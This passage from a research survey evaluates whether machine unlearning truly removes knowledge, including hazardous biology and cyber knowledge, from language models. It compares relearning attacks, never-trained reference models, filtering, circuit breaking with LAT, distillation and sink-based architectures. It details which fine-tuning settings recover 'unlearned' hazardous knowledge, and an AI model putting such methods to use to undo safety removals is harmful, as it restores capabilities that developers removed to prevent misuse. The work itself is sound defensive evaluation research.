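In RTT, the attacker has some of the forgotten facts. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) studies benign relearning, an attack in which the attacker may have only loosely related public text. The attacker needs access to the model's weights or a fine-tuning service, and the fine-tuning text must not answer the test questions.

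In one experiment, researchers unlearned the Harry Potter books from Llama-2-7B, then fine-tuned it on excerpts with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. The unlearned model answered "Emily" when asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, but after fine-tuning it answered "Hermione Granger". In a similar experiment with TOFU, the attacker recovered book titles that were absent from the fine-tuning data. The attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time after brief unlearning and less often after longer unlearning. Longer fine-tuning did not always help the attacker. In the TOFU experiment, success fell after about 40 steps, so an evaluator who checked only at the end would have underestimated how much knowledge remained.

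*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that text on a related topic had little advantage over other text in recovering forgotten knowledge when every dataset got the same number of updates and the best result during training was used. For Harry Potter, even the filler text "Lorem ipsum" worked about as well as text about the books. The BLUR benchmark had earlier concluded that related text works best, but it trained for one pass through each dataset, so larger datasets got more updates, and it measured recovery only at the end.

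The filler result is weaker evidence of retained knowledge than it appears. The score measures overlap in wording with the original model's answers, so it could rise just because fine-tuning makes a model with garbled output write normally again.

Yoon and colleagues' next experiment avoids this problem by counting only exact names. They unlearned ten of TOFU's authors and asked for each author's full name, giving the birthplace and date of birth as clues. One attacker trained on other questions about the same ten authors. Another trained on questions that also asked for full names but concerned different authors, whom the model was supposed to remember. To measure the resemblance in form, Yoon and colleagues used

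$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

where $d$ is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other and $|s|$ is a text's length. The questions about different authors scored 0.45 for similarity to the test questions, and those about the same authors scored 0.23.

Retraining on questions about different authors consistently recovered more names than retraining on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, the former brought names back within a few updates, while the latter recovered none however long the attacker trained, even though those questions contain the missing names. One of them asks where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born and gives the answer, Kuwait City. So an attack can fail even when its training data states the answer, if the data states it in a different form from the test.

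The success is good evidence that the names were still in the weights, since questions about other people do not reveal them and nobody could guess a full name exactly. RTT is such a strong attack partly because T and V have the same format, so fine-tuning on T lifts whatever block unlearning placed on questions of that form.

Yoon and colleagues propose a defence called syntactic diversification, which rewrites the forget-set questions in many forms before unlearning. It reduced benign relearning and did less damage to the model's other abilities. It may remove more of the knowledge or block more ways of asking for it. To find out which, an evaluator would have to run RTT in several formats, including some that the rewriting didn't produce.

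### How much the attacker's settings matter

*Distance Is Not Enough* shows how much the result of a relearning attack depends on choices that papers often don't vary. It unlearned a tenth of TOFU's authors from a one-billion-parameter Llama model and measured extraction strength, which is one minus the share of an answer that an evaluator has to supply before the model completes the rest word for word. A score of 1 means that the model gives the whole answer from the question alone. The paper also ran the same attacks on a never-trained reference, a model fine-tuned only on the other authors.

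Before any attack, RMU scored 0.035, lower than the reference's 0.060. One pass of fine-tuning on the forget and retain sets together raised the score only to 0.047 at a low learning rate. Doubling the learning rate raised it to 0.461. At ten times that rate, the score fell to 0.134 because the attack had damaged the model.

The choice of data mattered as much. One pass over the retain set alone left RMU at 0.039, and one pass over the forget set alone left it at 0.038, compared with 0.461 for the two together. A pass over the small forget set involves only about 50 updates, which may be too few.

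The optimiser also made a large difference. All five used the highest learning rate, at which even the standard one mostly damaged the models, so some of the failures may come from a learning rate that didn't suit the optimiser. One alternative, Adagrad, raised RMU to 0.597 at this rate without hurting the model's general performance.

The table shows extraction strength over the course of the attack on both sets. Forget-retain pruning, which the paper introduces, zeroes the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set.

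| Passes through the data | Never-trained reference | RMU | NPO | Forget-retain pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

The attacker trains on the same answers that the test uses, so this is not RTT. The results are still interpretable because the rise in the reference model's score measures how much the attack teaches. After ten passes, that score had risen a good deal, but each unlearned model's score had risen at least twice as much. The pruned model looked almost the same as the reference before the attack but clearly different afterwards.

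The title refers to an earlier proposal that unlearning is more robust when it moves the weights further from their original values. The paper argues that it matters more which weights change. In a linear layer, fine-tuning cannot change a weight whose input is zero on the fine-tuning data, so an edit to weights that are active only on forgotten material should survive an attacker who has only retain-set text. A score based on this idea had a rank correlation of −0.78 with recovery over 30 models, compared with −0.36 for distance from the original weights. This helps explain why some models resist recovery, but it doesn't show that the knowledge was removed. The argument also weakens when the attacker has forgotten text that activates those weights.

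Evaluators should report a model's final score after retraining as well as the gain, because the gain alone can be misleading. In one of the paper's controls, adding random noise to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter model, barely lowered its accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions, from 58.3% to 56.2%. Fine-tuning on retain-set data then lowered it by another 2.7 points. Judged only by how much knowledge returned, this model would look extremely robust, though it had forgotten almost nothing.

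### Minor components and an attacker who knows the method

The lowest RTT scores on pretrained facts come mostly from methods that unlearn selectively. Xiao and colleagues steer unlearning away from the dominant directions of a model's activations and into minor ones. Adding this restriction to RMU alone barely helped on biology and cybersecurity, but it lowered the score after RTT on the Years dataset from 64.3% to 54.9%. The restriction gave its lowest scores when combined with Sondej and Yang's filter for shared representations and with MLP breaking, which trains the feed-forward layers' outputs away from their original values.

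On filtered WMDP-Bio questions, the original Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.0%. The model with the filter scored 22.1% after unlearning and 29.7% after RTT. When unlearning was also restricted to minor directions, the model scored 22.8% after unlearning and 26.4% after RTT, which is close to chance. The restriction also lowered the score after RTT from 37.2% to 31.6% on cybersecurity and from 39.4% to 30.9% on the Years dataset. General ability barely changed.

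The biology result is based on V, which has only about 29 questions (a fifth of the 144 in the dataset), so a single question can move the score by more than three points. Xiao and colleagues also chose the number of directions to avoid partly to get low scores after RTT, which makes RTT less of a held-out test. But the method also did better than the filter alone on two other model families, Gemma and Qwen, so some benefit is likely.

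Xiao and colleagues then tried an attack aimed at how their method works. The attacker has the original model and fine-tunes the unlearned one until its activations on T match the original's. The evaluator tests V as before. On cybersecurity, the attack raised a model unlearned by gradient ascent from 25.2% to 58.6%, but raised the minor-component model only from 25.8% to 28.7%. On biology, the minor-component model rose from 23.9% to 28.0%.

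They describe this as a strictly stronger threat than RTT. In practice, it recovered slightly less than RTT from the minor-component model on cybersecurity and slightly more on biology. Like RTT, it assumes that repairing the model on T will also repair it on V.

Their own theory gives a reason to doubt that assumption. They argue that minor directions mostly encode what is specific to each example, so an attacker who trains on other examples cannot reconstruct the changes. RTT would then fail whether unlearning had erased the facts or had only blocked each one separately, which is the gap that Deeb and Roger describe. Xiao and colleagues tested only relearning. An attack that needs no transfer between facts, such as removing directions from the activations or optimising a prompt, would test their method better.

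### RTT on hardened models

The nearest published results for hardened models are in an appendix to the same paper. Xiao and colleagues ran RTT on models they had hardened against small weight changes with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). The table gives accuracy after RTT, first without SAM, then with it. Before unlearning, the model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity, 64.0% on biology and 68.4% on Years.

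| Unlearning method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 57.0 → 57.7 | 69.0 → 62.4 | 64.0 → 63.7 |
| NPO | 57.1 → 57.7 | 66.7 → 61.9 | 63.4 → 62.9 |
| RMU | 54.6 → 53.5 | 49.8 → 49.0 | 64.3 → 65.6 |
| RMU with filter | 50.5 → 49.2 | 47.6 → 33.0 | 37.4 → 36.6 |
| MLP breaking with filter | 37.2 → 28.5 | 29.7 → 31.4 | 39.4 → 36.9 |

The table omits MLP breaking without the filter because the paper prints the same five numbers for its SAM version on both cybersecurity and Years. At least one set is probably a copying error.

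With gradient ascent and NPO, hardening barely changed how much RTT recovered. On cybersecurity, both hardened models returned to the original score, so by this test SAM had removed essentially nothing. Hardening helped a great deal in two cases, both with the filter. In the biology case, general ability also fell, from 63.7% to 57.2% on MMLU. In the cybersecurity case, the score of 28.5% is lower than even the minor-component method's, which suggests that hardening can improve selective unlearning. The test had only about 41 questions, so this result needs repeating.

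Shankar and colleagues describe a report that NPO with SAM is as robust as TAR. If that is right, a method can match TAR in such tests and still leave nearly all the knowledge in the model.

We found no published RTT result for a model hardened with LAT or TAR. Deeb and Roger did not test TAR because, they say, fine-tuning with added matrices was already known to break it. Sheshadri and colleagues' relearning test of LAT used two forget-set examples, compared with 628 facts in RTT. Sondej and colleagues recommend testing their MUDMAN method with RTT but do not report doing so.

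A hardened model's score on V would be evidence of removal only if it stayed near chance after RTT on facts from pretraining. The attacker would need to search widely over learning rates, optimisers and training lengths, use several question formats, and show that the same search recovers the facts from a model known to conceal them. A model that blocks each fact separately could still pass this test, so it should also withstand attacks that don't depend on T. The experiment could use the TAR and RMU+LAT models that researchers have already released, because Deeb and Roger's RTT can be applied to models that someone else has unlearned.

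## Comparison with models that never learned the material

RTT works only if the facts the attacker trains on don't help with the facts in the test, which is hard to guarantee. An evaluator who has a never-trained reference doesn't need this guarantee. The evaluator runs the same attack on the unlearned model and on a comparable model trained without the target material, then tests both at intervals. The quantity of interest is the gap

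$$G(t)=\text{acc}_U(t)-\text{acc}_N(t)$$

where $\text{acc}_U(t)$ and $\text{acc}_N(t)$ are the accuracies of the unlearned model and the never-trained reference after $t$ steps of the attack. Any improvement in the reference must come from what the attack teaches, including how to take the test. If unlearning removed the knowledge, the two recovery curves should stay close together. If the unlearned model improves much faster, it probably still had some of the knowledge.

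The comparison is fair only if the target material is the only difference between the two models. This is easy to arrange for invented facts, because researchers add them by fine-tuning. For hazardous biology, researchers have to pretrain a second model without it.

### Pretraining without hazardous biology

For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, under a computing contract worth $476,000. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For the others, they first filtered out documents related to the subjects of WMDP-Bio.

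The filter used a list of 6,178 technical terms. The strong version dropped every document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase with more scientific text. The weak version was the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it passed the flagged documents to a classifier, which restored about half of them. Training for the filtered models repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. In a test on labelled documents, the list caught 98% of the relevant ones, so the filtered models have almost no knowledge of the material, but their training data may have included a few relevant documents.

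The researchers then applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, once alone and once with LAT, whose attacker perturbed six layers and took four steps per update. They left out TAR, which they considered expensive and delicate.

### Questions that a model can guess

The filtered models also show that a model can score above 25% on WMDP-Bio without having learned the material. Always choosing the longest option gives 46%. Three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when shown only the options, without the question. All three answered correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 expected if they had guessed independently at random.

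*Deep Ignorance* therefore reports two further scores. One covers the 868 questions that remain after the 405 are removed. The other comes from a cloze test, in which the model is never shown the options together. The evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to each answer by itself, adjusts for length and takes the most probable as the model's choice. The cloze test covers only 1,076 of the questions because the rest make no sense without the list of options.

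| Model | All questions | 405 guessable | 868 others | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

The strongly filtered model scored about 15 points above chance on the full test, although it had read almost none of the relevant text. It scored at chance on the cloze test, so much of its score on the full test must come from comparing the options.

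Several of the models tested by Che and colleagues scored 24% to 26% after unlearning. They had a different base model, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a model that merely lacked the hazardous facts would probably have scored higher. Scores this low suggest that unlearning also disrupted the models' ability to make sensible guesses about biology.

"Guessable" is a slightly misleading label for the 405 questions. The unfiltered model beat the strongly filtered one by 24 points on these and by only 8.5 on the others, so knowledge helped more on the questions that were supposed to be answerable without it. A model that knows the subject can sometimes recognise the one true statement among four without seeing the question. Removing these questions makes the test harder to game, but it also discards some real evidence of knowledge.

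The filtered models might also have done worse because the filter removed examples of multiple-choice biology questions. To check this, the researchers trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents that excluded the hazardous topics. Both gained about two points on the 868 questions, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap.

### Circuit breaking with LAT against ignorance

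The activation attack in *Deep Ignorance* is similar to the one LAT trains against. It searches for a perturbation that makes a model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applies it to the test questions. Circuit breaking with LAT withstood this attack better than filtering did on multiple choice, but filtering did better on the cloze test.

The attack raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores more than the researchers expected, even though these models had never learned the material. Since the attack failed on the cloze test, they suspect that the perturbation led the models to use general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. Without the filtered models for comparison, the same rise in score would have looked like recovered knowledge.

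Training on false information caused a similar problem. The researchers had a language model rewrite hazardous biology papers so that they were wrong, and added the results to the training data of filtered models. They expected this to lower the models' scores, but it often raised them. They guess that the texts made the models more familiar with biological concepts, which helped them exploit clues in the questions. A rise in WMDP-Bio accuracy after training on biology text is therefore ambiguous unless a model that never learned the material gets the same training.

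In the most informative attack, the researchers fine-tuned every model on WikiText, a collection of ordinary Wikipedia articles, rather than on biology text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, with or without LAT, and the hazardous knowledge came back. The filtered models' scores didn't change.

This is strong evidence that the model trained with LAT had kept the knowledge. If its score had risen because a few Wikipedia articles contained relevant facts, or because fine-tuning makes any model better at the test, the filtered models' scores should have risen too. The experiment covers only one configuration of LAT, combined with circuit breaking, but its result agrees with what Che and colleagues found for RMU with LAT, and it includes the control that their study lacked.

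### How long ignorance lasts

The researchers also fine-tuned the models on the WMDP-Bio forget set, which consists of papers like those the filter was designed to remove, so this attack does teach the target material. It ran for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens. *Deep Ignorance* reports that the filtered models resisted it for more than ten times as long as existing post-training defences did.

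The recovery curves differ in shape as well as length. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared RMU with filtering in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. When an attacker fine-tuned the models on the removed subject, the RMU models' error dropped almost at once, while the filtered models' error fell gradually. A sudden drop suggests that fine-tuning is removing a block on knowledge the model still has. At the largest size, restoring a model trained without the relevant documents took 1.5 times as many tokens as restoring the RMU model, and restoring one trained with the individual relevant words removed took 13 times as many.

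Models that never learned the material can also be taught it cheaply. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one of the long fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $50 in computing time. Good training data may be the larger expense, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Maiwald and colleagues pretrained their own models to predict missing parts of protein sequences, leaving all viral proteins out of the training data. Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins restored the lost performance at every model size. The cost rose with size, to at most about $80 for the largest model, which had three billion parameters.

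### Facts supplied in the prompt

A model that lacks a fact should still be able to use it when someone supplies it. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 new questions, each written from the abstract of a biology paper. The closed-book version gave the model only the question, and the open-book version added the abstract, which contained the answer.

The filtered models did well on the open-book test, but models with circuit breaking did badly even though the test provided the answer. That failure is an advantage for a developer worried about misuse, because someone could give a filtered model a search tool to look up the missing information. Filtering and circuit breaking together gave the broadest protection, although no model withstood fine-tuning combined with the open-book test.

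This result is evidence against removal, because a model that had only forgotten the facts could still read them in the text provided. A model that fails the open-book test has trouble processing the subject, which would lower its closed-book score whether or not the facts were still in its weights.

### Copying an ignorant model

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues used a model that had never learned the material as both a teacher and a reference. In their experiments, a model that matched the outputs of such a model almost perfectly still relearned the material much faster.

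In one experiment the ability to be removed was Korean. They pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and an otherwise identical "oracle" on the English alone. They then trained two students to copy the oracle's predictions on both languages:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r\cup D_f}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_O(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

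Here $\pi_O$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the next-token probabilities of the oracle and the student, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. The divergence fell close to zero for both.

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the oracle and both students on Korean for 500 steps, trying several learning rates and keeping the attacker's best result. The student that started from the bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned it at about the same speed as the oracle. They found the same pattern in a second experiment, which aimed to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

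The two students had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, so the difference must come from the weights they started with. Testing their ordinary outputs could not have revealed it. Most unlearning methods train a model's outputs on the forget set in some way, and at best they can achieve the agreement that the first student reached.

Because the attacker trained on Korean itself, the experiment does not show exactly what the first student had kept. The student may have retained Korean vocabulary and grammar, or only internal features that make Korean easy to learn. These two possibilities are hard to separate for a skill like a language.

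### What distillation changes

The student with random weights suggests a way to make unlearning more thorough. Developers rarely have an oracle, but they can produce a rough substitute with ordinary unlearning. Lee and colleagues made models unlearn either Korean or multiplication and division, using gradient difference, RMU, or a method that makes the model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. They then trained a new network with random weights to copy the unlearned model, a process called distillation that developers already use to make smaller and cheaper models.

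The distilled models relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models they were distilled from, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. RMU gave the weakest result on arithmetic. Its unlearned model was also a worse teacher than the one produced by the uncertainty-based method. The RMU model had 62% accuracy on problems it should still have been able to solve and 6.8% on those it should not, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the other model.

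The case that knowledge has been removed is stronger for distillation than for hardening, because distillation trains a new network and discards the old weights. The new network receives only the old one's predictions, so by the data processing inequality it can't learn more from the old network than those predictions contain. If unlearning has hidden a fact so well that it doesn't affect any prediction used in the distillation, the new network can't learn that fact from the old one.

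*Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) found, however, that student models trained on a teacher's full output probabilities could learn facts the teacher had memorised, even when those facts were held out of the students' training. The paper mostly studies small networks, with one test on a language model, so it is unclear how much would leak from an unlearned model of realistic size.

Full distillation is expensive because the developer has to train a network from scratch. Lee and colleagues reduce the cost by damaging the unlearned model instead of discarding it, then using distillation to repair it. They call this UNDO. The damaged weights are

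$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_U+\alpha\beta N$$

where $\theta_U$ is the unlearned model's weights, $N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialise a network, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard, and $\beta$ scales the noise. They measure robustness on a scale set by the never-trained reference:

$$R=\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

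where each $P$ is a model's performance on the forget set after relearning. A value of 0 means no improvement over ordinary unlearning, and 1 means that the model relearned as slowly as one trained on filtered data. Robustness rose with $\alpha$, and so did the computing needed for repair. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched filtering for 60% to 80% of the cost of retraining.

Lee and colleagues also compared UNDO with SAM and representation noising. Both did well under weak relearning attacks but deteriorated considerably by 500 steps, whereas UNDO stayed closer to the filtered model.

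UNDO did less well on hazardous knowledge. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version of it, with $\alpha=0.25$ and no noise, to Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. The model relearned WMDP questions more slowly under seven kinds of attack, but its MMLU score fell by 4.9 points on average, and other methods balanced resistance to relearning against MMLU performance about as well. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little repair, since the text they used for distillation amounted to only 0.015% of the original training data. They also had no Gemma trained without the hazardous material for comparison, so the test can't show how close the model came to never having learned it.

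### Models built for later removal

A developer who expects deletion requests can prepare for them during pretraining. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) divide the neurons in certain layers into a shared backbone, which is active on all text, and a pool of "sinks". Each source, such as an article or a publisher, activates its own small random selection of sinks. In their Wikipedia model, each of these layers had 500 backbone neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each of about six million articles used 100 of the sinks.

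Nobody labels which facts belong in the sinks. A fact found in only one article produces the same learning signal in the backbone as in that article's sinks, but updates from every other article interfere with learning it in the backbone. The sinks therefore learn the fact first. The model then predicts the fact correctly, so further training does little to store it in the backbone. Facts that recur in many articles collect in the backbone. To unlearn an article, the developer switches off its sinks.

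Ghosal and colleagues compared switching off an article's sinks with retraining the model without that article. Switching off the sinks removed the facts that the retrained model didn't know and kept the ones that the retrained model could work out from other articles. Unlearning with gradient ascent or NPO damaged related facts about as fast as the article's own facts.

Ghosal and colleagues tested relearning on the Harry Potter books. They trained a billion-parameter model on web text and the books, treating the books as a single source, and a reference model on the web text alone. After switching off the books' sinks, they fine-tuned on part of the books and measured the error on another part. The recovery curve closely followed the reference's. When they instead used NPO to unlearn the books from a standard model, fine-tuning reversed the unlearning within ten steps. The optimised prompts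 needed to extract passages from the books were also about as long for the model with its sinks off as for the reference.

This method has some of the best evidence for removal among those that let a model learn the material first. But the evidence concerns the network with the sinks switched off. If a developer published all the weights, anyone who knew how the sinks were assigned could switch them on again. Permanent removal requires setting those neurons' weights to zero, which Ghosal and colleagues describe as an option. The developer also has to define the sources before pretraining, and the largest model tested had a billion parameters. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that confines the target knowledge to designated parameters during training, and likewise reports a resistance to fine-tuning that ordinary unlearning lacks.

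### A model that is harder to teach than an ignorant one

Relearning as slowly as a never-trained reference doesn't show that a model has as little knowledge of the material. A method called DETER illustrates why. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models on web text after filtering out the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents.

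They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted new papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered text did. The table gives results for models with about a billion parameters. Medical error is measured on questions before the attack, relative to the unfiltered model.

| Training | Medical error | Tokens needed to catch up | Relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | +1.27 | 0.10 million | 1.0 |
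| Filtering individual words | +3.04 | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | +4.69 | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| DETER | +4.09 | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

DETER's advantage over filtering grew with model size, from about 3 times as many tokens in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. The damage to general text prediction was slight. The protection is still small in absolute terms, since two million tokens is about 0.01% of the tokens used to pretrain the model. Glarou and Jaggi also pretrained only one model per configuration.

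The DETER model took 20 times as much text to teach as the filtered model, but it can hardly know less about the removed documents than a model that never trained on them. It did train on them, though in reverse, so its weights depend on their content. By the information standard, it could contain more about them than the filtered model does. A method can therefore make a model more resistant to learning without removing more of its knowledge.

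Nobody knows exactly where the resistance comes from. A worse starting point doesn't fully explain it, because the RMU model began with a higher medical error than DETER but needed only about a fourteenth as much text to catch up. In another test, Glarou and Jaggi let gradient ascent and ordinary training share the optimiser's running averages of past gradients. This made the smallest model look far worse at medicine before the attack, but nearly all of the extra error disappeared within the first few steps. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether their methods differ in how much knowledge remains or only in how the model organises it.

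In the reverse case, a model has the knowledge but is slow to train because its weights were rescaled. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* fine-tuned the models from *Deep Ignorance* on WMDP-Bio for 293 updates. The unfiltered model typically reached 60% accuracy on the training questions after 125 updates, and the strongly filtered one after 150. Rescaling some of the unfiltered model's weights, without changing its outputs, delayed this to 225 updates. Judged by training speed, the rescaled model seemed to have less knowledge than the filtered model, which had never been trained on the material.

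Rescaling could also make the filtered model learn faster. Its final accuracy on the training questions rose from 58.5% to 69.3%, about the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9%. Three short runs per model are too little evidence for the paper's suggestion that filtering may offer little or no resistance to an attacker who can rescale. On questions held out from the fine-tuning, the filtered model reached 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%, even though only the filtered model was rescaled.

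An experiment on a small text classifier shows the problem with recovery curves especially clearly. After unlearning one task, the classifier needed about 252 steps to relearn it, while a version that had never learned the task needed only 75. By that comparison, the unlearned classifier seems to contain less knowledge of the task than the one that never learned it. But when the researchers rescaled one of the unlearned classifiers without changing its outputs or the information in its weights, the number of steps fell from 280 to 25, which would suggest that it had retained knowledge of the task.

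A gap between recovery curves is weak evidence about whether unlearning removed the knowledge when the attack trains on the target material, whichever model learns faster. The evidence is much stronger when the training text doesn't contain the answers, as in the WikiText attack on circuit breaking with LAT. A hardened model that withstood the WikiText attack would still need to be tested against other attacks, since its weights might respond slowly to fine-tuning.
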